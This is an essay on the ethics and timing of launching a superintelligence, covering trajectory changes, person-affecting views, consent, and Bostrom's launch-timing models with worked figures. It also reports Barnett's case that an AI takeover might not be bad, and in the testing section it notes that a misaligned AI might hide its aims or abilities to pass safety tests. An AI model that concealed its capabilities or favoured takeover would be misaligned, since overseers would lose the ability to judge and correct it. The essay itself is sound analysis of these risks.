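Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguished two ways an act can affect the distant future. It can speed up development, so that the world reaches the same stages sooner, or change the trajectory, so that the world heads somewhere else. Thomas Edison mainly sped things up, since somebody else would have invented the light bulb. The framers of the American constitution changed the trajectory, because other people would have written a different document and later generations have found theirs hard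 to alter. According to *Past and future trajectory changes*, an effect counts as a trajectory change only if it lasts extremely long, matters morally and would not have happened a little later anyway, which rules out merely hastening an event.

Beckstead assumed an expected future of about ten billion years. Reducing existential risk by one in a million adds 10,000 years to the expected future, while faster progress could gain a few decades at best. He still left room for priorities other than existential risk, because a slight, permanent improvement in moral values might make the whole future a thousandth better and might be easier to achieve.

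Beckstead also noticed that speed can change the risk. Suppose the coming century carries a 1% chance of war between nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that this kills everybody. If getting through the century a year faster cuts the chance of war by a hundredth, it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. That reduction is worth 100 expected years, a hundred times as much as the year itself. Beckstead invented these figures and accepted that someone else's might show a loss of 100 years. Either way, on the impersonal view, the value of hastening depends almost entirely on how it changes the risk.

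Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that past progress has been very good for people but that speeding it up may do little good in the long run. Growth has to slow eventually, because an economy that grew by 2% a year would be about 10⁶⁸ times its present size after 8,000 years, and the galaxy has only about that many atoms. People who live after growth has slowed will hardly care which century it happened in. If the world of 1800 had become the world of 1900 overnight, people in the nineteenth century would have gained a great deal, but later events would just have happened a hundred years earlier. Most of the dangers that could end history also come from human inventions, so faster progress brings the problems sooner as well as the solutions.

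Natural dangers are an exception, because the timing of events such as asteroid impacts does not depend on technological progress. Christiano put the chance of a natural catastrophe or contact with aliens at less than 0.01% a year. A critic replied that this could still add up to about 10% over a thousand years. That is true, but reaching safety one year sooner avoids only one year of the danger. On these grounds, speeding up progress by a year is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.01 percentage points to human-made risks.

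Toby Ord has since shown that the value of faster progress depends on what eventually brings humanity to an end. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he measures the value of the future as the area under a curve of how well things go at each moment. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he considers what happens if everything, from medicine to morals, is permanently a year ahead of where it would have been. The whole curve then shifts a year earlier, but humanity's end may or may not come a year earlier too.

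Suppose life has five periods left, with quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 15. If the end has a fixed date, such as when the Sun burns out, advancing progress by one period gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a total of 20. If progress itself causes the end, perhaps through an invention that kills everyone, the same advance leaves only 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 14. Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

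Ord did not estimate which kind of end is more likely, but the possible gain from faster progress can be much larger than the possible loss. In the example, faster progress gains 5 if the end is fixed and loses 1 if it moves, so it is a good bet unless the chance that the end moves is greater than five in six. Uncertainty about the end is therefore not a reason to oppose progress in general.

Hastening AI may not speed up research on controlling it. Ord calls such uneven advances differential progress, and he warns that if only some kinds of progress are good to advance, advancing the others alone may be worse than advancing everything together.

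### People who are dying now

Roughly 60 million people die every year. If a superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases, postponing it for ten years might lead to 600 million avoidable deaths. The people who would die already exist, and many of them are afraid of dying. Advocates of speed argue that a moral theory is mistaken if it treats their deaths as negligible beside 10³⁸ people who may never exist.

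Bostrom accepted in 2003 that speed matters much more on the person-affecting view. On that view, extinction would deprive each living person of perhaps 40 years on average, which would be terrible but comparable to the harm done by poverty and disease. Living people might also survive long enough to enjoy an advanced civilisation, and Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%. The benefit could be so large that even a small chance would matter greatly.

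The philosophical case for the person-affecting view starts with parents deciding whether to have a child. The child would be happy, and nobody else would be better or worse off. If the parents decide against it, no child has missed anything. If one outcome can be better than another only by being better for somebody, then the outcome with the child is no better. The same reasoning applies to the trillions of people who might be born in the future.

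Beckstead argues that this reasoning has implausible consequences, especially in cases of extinction. He also considers a compromise in which possible people count for less than others. If they count for almost as much, the compromise hardly differs from the impersonal view, and if they count for very little, it has the same problems as ignoring them. Even if possible people count for a millionth as much as others, the loss on Bostrom's lower estimate is equivalent to ten million ordinary lives every second.

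Beckstead discusses only which outcomes are better and sets aside what people owe to each other. A doctor may owe more to the patient in front of her than to a larger number of strangers, and a government may have special duties to its living citizens. Those duties include not exposing them to a catastrophe, however, so concern for the living does not automatically favour speed. There are about eight billion people, so a launch that carries an extra 10% risk of killing everybody causes 800 million expected deaths, more than the ten-year delay would. The two are equal at a risk of 7.5%. Counting deaths is crude because a child loses more years of life than a ninety-year-old, but life-expectancy calculations can correct for this.

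### AI successors

The researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that losing the whole future would be overwhelmingly bad, but he denies that an AI takeover would cause that loss. An asteroid that killed everybody might leave the universe empty, but an AI that did so might go on to build a civilisation across many galaxies. Its members might have lives worth living, and an impartial utilitarian should count those lives as much as human ones.

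Barnett concludes that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian value. He compares a takeover by AI with the way each human generation dies and leaves the world to the next. He agrees that a takeover would be a disaster for the people killed, but he thinks living people should accept a fairly low risk of it, below about 15%, in return for much better medicine. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he compares three moral perspectives and finds that only one clearly supports a long delay to make AI safer, and that standard total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, does not.

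Some of the arguments Barnett opposes share his starting point. Beckstead, for example, uses "humanity" to include any valuable successors, whatever their species. The dispute is therefore about how good a future run by AI would be.

On the impersonal view, Barnett's conclusion follows only if the expected value of an AI civilisation is almost as high as that of one people still control, or higher. If an AI civilisation would be 90% as valuable, preventing a takeover would save only a tenth of the future's value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify about a million years of delay instead of ten million. At 99.9%, the same reduction would still justify about 10,000 years.

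Critics doubt this because AI systems may not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them might contain no welfare, and because they may want things that nobody should value. A comment on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* adds that which beings exist could matter far more than how many exist, and that other people who reflect carefully are more likely than an unfamiliar machine to reach values like one's own.

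Barnett replies that the outcome could be better or worse than expected, since AI systems might be kinder than people and a long delay might entrench human faults. If an AI civilisation is equally likely to be half or one and a half times as valuable as a human one, the two have the same expected value, and preventing a takeover gains nothing on average.

Yet the same uncertainty gives people a reason to find out more before they act. If they wait and learn that AI successors would be better, they can still hand over the future, but they cannot take it back once they have lost control. Waiting has this benefit only if research can establish whether AI successors would be better and people would act on what they learned. Barnett's argument is a good reason to study machine consciousness and values, but it provides little evidence that a takeover would be harmless.

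### Futures worse than extinction

On a suffering-focused view, preventing suffering takes priority over creating happiness, so survival could be worse than extinction. If one in a hundred of Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives were miserable, there would be 10³⁶ miserable lives in every century. Anyone who thinks that one miserable life outweighs a hundred happy ones would have to call that future bad overall, and conclude that a delay in settling space would prevent more harm than good.

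Brian Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, left open whether a takeover by a rogue AI would cause more suffering than other outcomes. Such an AI might settle the galaxy without regard for the suffering of weaker creatures, but people might also spread suffering widely. He would still prefer governments to spend less on AI research.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* gives a more direct reason to avoid haste. Teams in an arms race want a system that can win, so they are less likely to guard against creating simulated beings or parts of programs that can suffer. A slower race would also give groups with different values time to agree on how to shape AI. People who hold a suffering-focused view and people who share Bostrom's can therefore both favor caution, though they disagree about why extinction would be bad.

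Many people do not know whether the future would be good or bad overall. Suppose there is an 80% chance that civilisation survives, and that a surviving future has a 60% chance of being worth +1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1, for an average of 0.2. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds only 0.002 to the expected value. Raising the chance that a surviving future is good from 60% to 61% adds 0.016, eight times as much. If good and bad futures are equally likely, raising the chance of survival or reaching the future sooner adds nothing, but making the future better is worth as much as before.

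Not knowing whether the future will be good or bad overall therefore weakens both the impersonal case for haste and the case for survival no matter what. Survivors may be able to discover which kind of future they are in and change course. If they could turn every bad future into one worth zero, the average in the 60–40 example would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. This is a reason to preserve both survival and the ability to change course. That ability helps little in the worst cases, however, where whoever holds power does not care about the suffering. A further problem for decision theory is whether anyone can estimate such probabilities at all.

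### Who may accept the gamble

All of these arguments weigh outcomes, but people may also object that they never consented to the risk. A mountaineer may accept a 5% risk of death to reach a summit, but she may not accept it on behalf of everyone in the valley, even if most of them would benefit. A laboratory that launches a dangerous superintelligence makes a similar choice for eight billion people who cannot opt out.

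Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* applies this objection to the head of Anthropic. It argues that companies invite the public to suggest how AI should behave, but a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build a technology this transformative at all. Amodei has endorsed part of this principle. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he rejected government by AI and wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. If that is right, it is hard to see why a promise of faster cures would entitle a company to decide for everyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called a cure for cancer in exchange for all human control "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to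 AI*.

Consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, doubts that any company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he concludes that not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that is better than letting AI systems take charge. If he is right, a public that voted for superintelligence under human control would be voting for something nobody knows how to provide.

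Decisions to slow down also affect people who did not consent to them. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company made that choice itself, without the agreement of any patient whose cure might arrive six weeks too late as a result. If every affected person could veto both launching and waiting, neither would be permissible.

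One argument for caution distinguishes harming people from failing to help them. A factory that releases a carcinogen harms the people who develop cancer, while a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure harms nobody. On this reasoning, launching the technology requires consent, but a company's decision to wait does not. A government ban is harder to justify because it stops other people from helping. Advocates of speed compare a ban to holding a gun to a surgeon's head while a patient dies. The comparison assumes that the operation endangers only the patient. If the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital, someone would have good reason to stop the surgeon.

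The patient would still deserve a say and an explanation, and a ban would be easier to justify if it ended on a set date unless voters renewed it. Societies already let governments hold back new medicines for testing, although some patients die in the meantime. A parliament can authorise such a delay for its own citizens and reverse it later, but it cannot consent to a launch on behalf of people in other countries, who would share the danger without a vote.

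## Mathematical models of when to launch

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer another year would make the launch and how many people would die in that year. Several economists and philosophers have used equations with these quantities to solve for the best launch date. The early models mostly took the impersonal view. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) summarised them and then built a model based on the interests of people already alive.

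### Growth models and background risk

The growth models start from the observation that as people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, but another year of life stays valuable. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones used this in 2007 to explain why rich societies spend a growing share of their income on health. As Bostrom recounts, Jones argued in 2016 that a society can therefore do best by restraining growth or directing its inventors towards safety.

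Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) models a society going through a "time of perils", when it can build technologies that could end civilisation but is still too poor to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth may raise the risk at first, but it can still improve the odds of long-run survival because the society becomes rich enough to pay for safety sooner.

In a later version, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell (2024) add that faster growth leaves less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a level carries a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 9.5% over fifty years but 4.9% over twenty-five. Faster growth therefore reduces risks that build up year by year, such as those from a stock of nuclear weapons, but it does not reduce the risk of a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence.

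*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) combines the background hazard people face while they wait with a one-off risk at launch, which falls as safety research advances. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly background hazard. With a hazard of 0.1% a year and a 90% chance of a safe launch now, another year of research is worthwhile if it raises that chance above about 90.09%.

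Jones (2024) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. His answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. For example, suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the yearly risk is 1%, and a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. The society should stop once that ratio reaches ten, because a 1% chance of losing everything then cancels a 10% rise in living standards.

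If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, that point comes after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. With the same AI, if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the point comes after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones also found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates, because longer lives do not lose their value as quickly as extra goods do.

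Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model by letting the economy grow without AI and by letting a pause or more investment make AI safer. Both changes give a society something to gain from a pause, whereas in Jones's simplest case stopping only ends the danger.

### Now or never

Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence with surgery for a fatal illness. A patient with advanced heart disease might die on the operating table, but will certainly die soon without the operation. Bostrom rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a person who declines to play is safe.

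His first model allows only two choices, launching now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and the average person would live another 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everybody at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

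(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

### How long to wait

People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let *p* be the present risk of catastrophe at launch and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. On average, a person who survives a launch lives another 1/*m*₁ years. Waiting one more year then has these effects on a person's life expectancy:

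- The person gains the year itself.
- The risk falls by *rp*, which adds *rp*/*m*₁ years.
- The person has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch, which costs *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years.

Waiting pays as long as the two gains exceed the loss. Setting them equal and solving for *p* gives the risk at which people should launch:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and the formula gives a launch threshold of 18.6%. The risk takes about 9.4 years to fall to that level from 50%, and about eight months from 20%. If the risk is already 5%, the best time to launch in this model is immediately. The next table gives results for other rates of progress.

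| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The 31.4 years in the first row corrects a slip in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which gives 14.3. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version found the slip by rerunning the equations.

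Whenever waiting is worthwhile, the risk at which one should launch does not depend on the starting risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a person who puts the present risk at 50% and another who puts it at 95% should both launch when it reaches 18.6%, and their launch dates are only about six years apart. Disagreement about how fast the risk falls matters much more. A person who expects it to fall by 1% a year should accept a launch at 69%, since further waiting would add so little safety. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because researchers soon finish most of the work. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but real.

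These waits would be considerably longer with a more realistic death rate. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, but his model uses 2.5%, or about 550,000 deaths a day. The higher rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years only because the model assumes that people of all ages are equally likely to die in any year. Most people now alive are at little risk of dying in the next decade, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes.

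With a death rate of 0.75% and risk falling by 10% a year, the formula puts the launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about eleven years, and if it starts at 50%, the wait grows from nine years to about twenty. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, which would shorten both waits somewhat. Even so, a seemingly harmless simplification makes the case for an early launch look much stronger than it is.

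### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table covers two starting risks, and all rows use his original death rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year. Each row also keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
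| Each later year counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Discounting gives less weight to a year of life the later it comes. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 immediate ones, and 40 expected years are worth about as much as 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. In the now-or-never case, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

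Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is high, which is right if safety improves by 10% a year or more. But if safety improves by only 1% a year, a 3% discount rate can add decades. With an initial risk of 50%, it changes an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, and with an initial risk of 80%, it lengthens the wait from 14 years to 76.

A better life after launch makes people more willing to launch early, but with a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would not justify a launch at more than 34% risk, because people would still improve their chance of reaching that life by waiting. Discounting the future makes people more willing to wait if they expect only a longer life, since the extra centuries are far off, but less willing if they expect a far better life, since they want it to begin soon.

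Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends at once. Bostrom represents this caution by raising the length of a life, after adjusting for discounting and quality, to the power 0.74, a typical figure from studies in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person should refuse the coin toss. This adjustment lengthens the wait somewhat. It also makes the risk at launch depend slightly on the starting risk, with a range of about 18% to 22% when the risk falls by 10% a year.

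### Building quickly and launching slowly

The models so far assume that AGI already exists and that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, AGI does not yet exist, and safety researchers must work on weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developers delay deploying it widely. Researchers can then study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

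He expects a burst of progress at the start of the second phase, followed by diminishing returns. In his scenarios, risk falls at 70% a year for 0.3 years, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% for the next five years, and at 2% after that. The first 1.3 years of the pause would cut the risk almost in half. At the 5% rate, the next five years would cut the remaining risk by only about a quarter.

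If AGI were available today, the best pause at that slower rate would last under four months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. With a starting risk of 50%, people would launch after the 1.3-year pause with a 26% chance that everyone dies.

Most of the best pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumed progress would slow. The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years appear often in his results because his three faster periods end at those times. If the rapid progress lasted three years instead of 1.3, the best pauses would often last three years too. His finding that a pause should last months or a few years therefore largely reflects his guess about how long the rapid progress would last.

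His strongest argument for hastening also comes from the two-phase model. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. If the decision-maker can speed up development without limit, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years earlier than normal. If a launch today would instead carry a 99% risk, the best launch date is about nine months later than normal.

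Early development looks good in this model because researchers learn faster once they have the real system. The model assumes that the same burst of progress follows however quickly engineers build AGI. But a project that rushed through ten years of work might understand its system less well, or have fewer safety researchers ready to study it. Hastening the first phase would then reduce the benefit of the pause.

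The best length of pause also depends on the death rate during it. Bostrom thinks nearly finished AGI is more likely to raise that rate than to lower it at first, since people could misuse it to make biological weapons while new medicines were still in trials. A doubled death rate would shorten the best pauses, while effective treatments for ageing would lengthen them. If deaths fell to the post-launch level during the pause, the best wait with an initial risk of 80% would grow from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

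### Testing before launch

A decision-maker who can test the system does not have to set a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's testing model, the risk when AGI first exists is equally likely to be any of seven values, from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing a test.

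Under these assumptions, a single failed test before researchers improve the system would raise their average estimate from 50% to about 80%, and a pass would lower it to about 20%. They should launch early after a series of passes and keep working after repeated failures. In some scenarios, tests make the average launch later and safer. In another, they bring it forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Tests increase the expected benefit in every scenario, by between 0.06% and 3.6%.

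The weak point is the assumption that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. In a footnote on a different argument in *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence might recognise its situation and hide its aims or abilities. If the most dangerous systems were the best at passing tests, a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety, and launching after several passes could do worse than launching after a fixed delay.

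### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date varies from person to person. Under the basic formula, if risk falls by 10% a year, a person who expects to live another ten years should accept a launch at 48% risk, while a person who expects to live another sixty should accept one at 13%. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom points out that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off (prioritarianism) would therefore usually favour an earlier launch.

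Bostrom considers a "full cup" view that would favour a later launch. It holds that dying before about seventy is bad, but that years beyond that add little. The old would gain less from a launch, while the young could lose the normal lifespan they were on course to have. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their relatives and other representatives had expected them to give up more.

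Older people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, just as younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That is less clear for a launch that might kill everyone, since a grandparent might consider a grandchild's early death far worse than the grandchild would consider the grandparent's death at ninety.

Bostrom summarizes his results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By this he means that developers should move quickly towards AGI, because people are dying and safety research will go faster once the system exists. They should then be ready to pause before using it widely, when each month of work improves safety the most. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could backfire if rivals ignored it.

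### The people and wishes left out

Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about existential risk, was shocked that Bostrom had written the paper. Haggstrom objects that the paper counts only people alive today and measures their well-being rather than their preferences. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for accepting even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. The paper also leaves out consent, which he thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

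Haggstrom calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions whenever somebody attacks them. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly predicted in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people would repeat the surgery comparison and the slogan as general support for acceleration, while the paper's defenders fell back on a narrow calculation with almost no relevance to policy.

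Bostrom told Kulveit he was not arguing that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it overall. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it can help to examine one part at a time. In replies to others under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that governments usually act on an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about living people in other countries. He also said that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice regardless of who makes it.

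These replies answer the charge that the calculation is worthless, but they do not fully answer the complaint about its presentation. The paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate comparison without saying that this holds only on a person-affecting view. Like other comparisons with surgery, this one assumes that the operation endangers only the patient.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much the answer depends on ignoring later generations. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, life expectancy is highest, at about 1,120 years, when people wait eight months to launch. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 years. The risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly with the launch date near its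 peak, so even a modest concern for future generations is enough to justify waiting about a decade longer.

Bostrom planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it out to keep the paper short and said the work might never get done. Binder's condition gives a rough idea of the result. On the impersonal view, as in the argument from astronomical waste, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that humanity is destroyed in the meantime, and the deaths of individuals hardly affect the best launch date. If that chance is 0.1% a year and the risk of launching falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 0.9%. That takes about 29 years if the risk starts at 20% and about 38 years if it starts at 50%. Safety research might not keep up such a pace for decades, but the comparison shows that the short waits result from the choice of whose deaths to count.

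In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk in the go/no-go model to stand for the share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everybody does. A commenter objected that, under the model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, but anyone who cares about later generations should prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children.

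In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy. He also thought that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results were the same, and that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. Both replies rely on moral considerations that the equations leave out.

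### Other outcomes and other cures

In the models, death is the worst possible outcome, but several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that a powerful few might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every catastrophe were as bad as a successful launch is good, the risk at which to launch would be half as high. With risk falling by 10% a year, that threshold would be 9.3%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% would grow from eight months to about seven years.

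Others pointed out that AI may not be the only way to live longer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines how a fall in death rates would change the best launch date, but does not estimate how likely such a fall is. In his replies under the paper, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (preserving dead bodies at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them) would be a reason to wait longer. He doubted that either would help many people soon, because research on ageing had been slow and almost nobody had chosen to be preserved. He did think present preservation methods might already work.

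Bostrom also admitted that the figure of 1,400 years was somewhat arbitrary. In the simplest model, raising it makes little difference. If people lived forever after a successful launch, the risk at which to launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Even this model therefore does not support one commenter's claim that a figure of a million or a billion years would have favoured immediate launch in all but extreme cases. A much smaller figure does matter. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the risk at which to launch would fall to 6.4%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% would be nearly eleven years.

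### What a year of waiting has to buy

Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk of launching a superintelligence. Bostrom therefore tries rates from 0% to 99% a year, and in the online version he advises readers not to dwell on the numbers. The launch times in his table for the basic model range from immediately to never, so the table cannot be used to decide when to launch.

The equations are more useful for working out how much one more year of delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile than for finding the best launch date. The next table gives this minimum reduction in percentage points. The first two columns of results count the lives of people now alive, without discounting, and the last counts only humanity's survival, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

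| Risk if launched now | At Bostrom's death rate, 2.5% | At the present death rate, 0.75% | For humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

If another year of research would lower the risk from 20% to 17%, waiting is right in every column. If it would lower the risk only to 19%, a person who uses Bostrom's death rate should launch, while the other two should wait. People who disagree about ethics may agree to wait another year if they expect safety research to make good progress.

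The models also imply that, on the person-affecting view, even a 10% risk of extinction does not justify a delay unless the delay would reduce that risk.

The models assume that risk falls steadily during a delay, as it might if researchers spent the time studying one system. If developers spent the time making the system more capable, the delay could increase the risk. To use any of these models, a laboratory would need to know how much its last year of safety work had lowered the chance of catastrophe, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

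## Decision theory when probabilities are missing

Nobody can yet supply the numbers that the timing models need. A laboratory director with a finished superintelligence still has to decide what to do with it, and leaving it switched off for another year is also a decision. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without reliable probabilities, but these rules lead to different decisions in the director's case.

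Suppose a good launch is worth 100, a bad launch that kills everybody is worth 0, and carrying on without superintelligence is worth 40. If *p* is the chance that the launch is good, launching has an expected value of 100*p*, which beats the status quo when *p* is above 0.4. The director asks several experts for *p*, and their answers range from 0.2 to 0.8.

### A single best guess

Orthodox Bayesians think a rational person should settle on one probability, however poor the evidence, and choose the act with the highest expected value. If the director settles on 0.5, launching has an expected value of 50 and she should launch.

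People who refuse to settle on a single probability can miss a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Adam Elga gave an example in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). One bet costs $10 if some claim is true and pays $15 if it is false, and another does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. But a person who thinks the claim's probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 may see no clear reason to take the first bet, then none to take the second, and so gain nothing.

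A best guess may have very little evidence behind it. The director launches if she sets *p* at 0.5 but not if she sets it at 0.35, and she may have no good argument for either figure. A principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them, does not help much, because the answer depends on how she lists the outcomes. If she lists them as "good" and "bad", *p* is one half and she should launch. If she lists them as utopia, extinction, permanent tyranny and slow decline, and counts only utopia as good, *p* is one quarter and she should not.

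*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) proposes keeping a single probability while also considering how fragile it is. A probability is fragile if further evidence would probably change it a lot. The director might assign 0.5 both to a fair coin landing heads and to a launch going well, but one new experiment could move her estimate for the launch to 0.3 or 0.8, while no amount of study would change her estimate for the coin. Fragility doesn't affect the expected value of launching today, but it matters if she can investigate before she decides.

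### A range of probabilities

Another approach is to keep the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), compares three rules for doing so:

- On the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Launching is better at 0.8 and the status quo is better at 0.2, so the director may do either.
- On the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range. Both acts fail, so she does wrong whatever she does.
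- On the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible.

None of these rules determines what she should do. Greaves prefers the supervaluational rule because it best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. A person who knew that launching and not launching were equally good could simply pick one. But Greaves doubts how much the discomfort proves. Governments face similarly conflicting arguments when they consider a war or a tax rise, as do individuals when they choose a degree, yet most people manage to decide.

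*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) defends the liberal rule, which it calls the maximality rule, as a plausible principle for deep uncertainty. Mogensen finds the rule hard to reconcile with many rankings of good causes that effective altruists have proposed, because an act's indirect effects are both very important and very hard to assess. The same difficulty arises for anyone who claims that morality requires hastening the singularity or delaying it.

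### Worst cases and precaution

A more cautious director might use maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is best. Launching could end at 0 and the status quo is worth 40, so she does not launch. She also does not launch if she compares each act's lowest expected value in the range, which is 20 for launching and 40 for the status quo.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for this kind of caution. Someone averse to ambiguity assumes the unfavourable end of the range because she lacks a precise probability. Someone who avoids risk gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when she knows the odds. If scientists establish that *p* is exactly 0.6, the ambiguity-averse director launches, for an expected value of 60. A risk-avoiding director might square the chance of the good outcome, which is one simple way to represent her caution, so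 she values the launch at only 36 and keeps the status quo.

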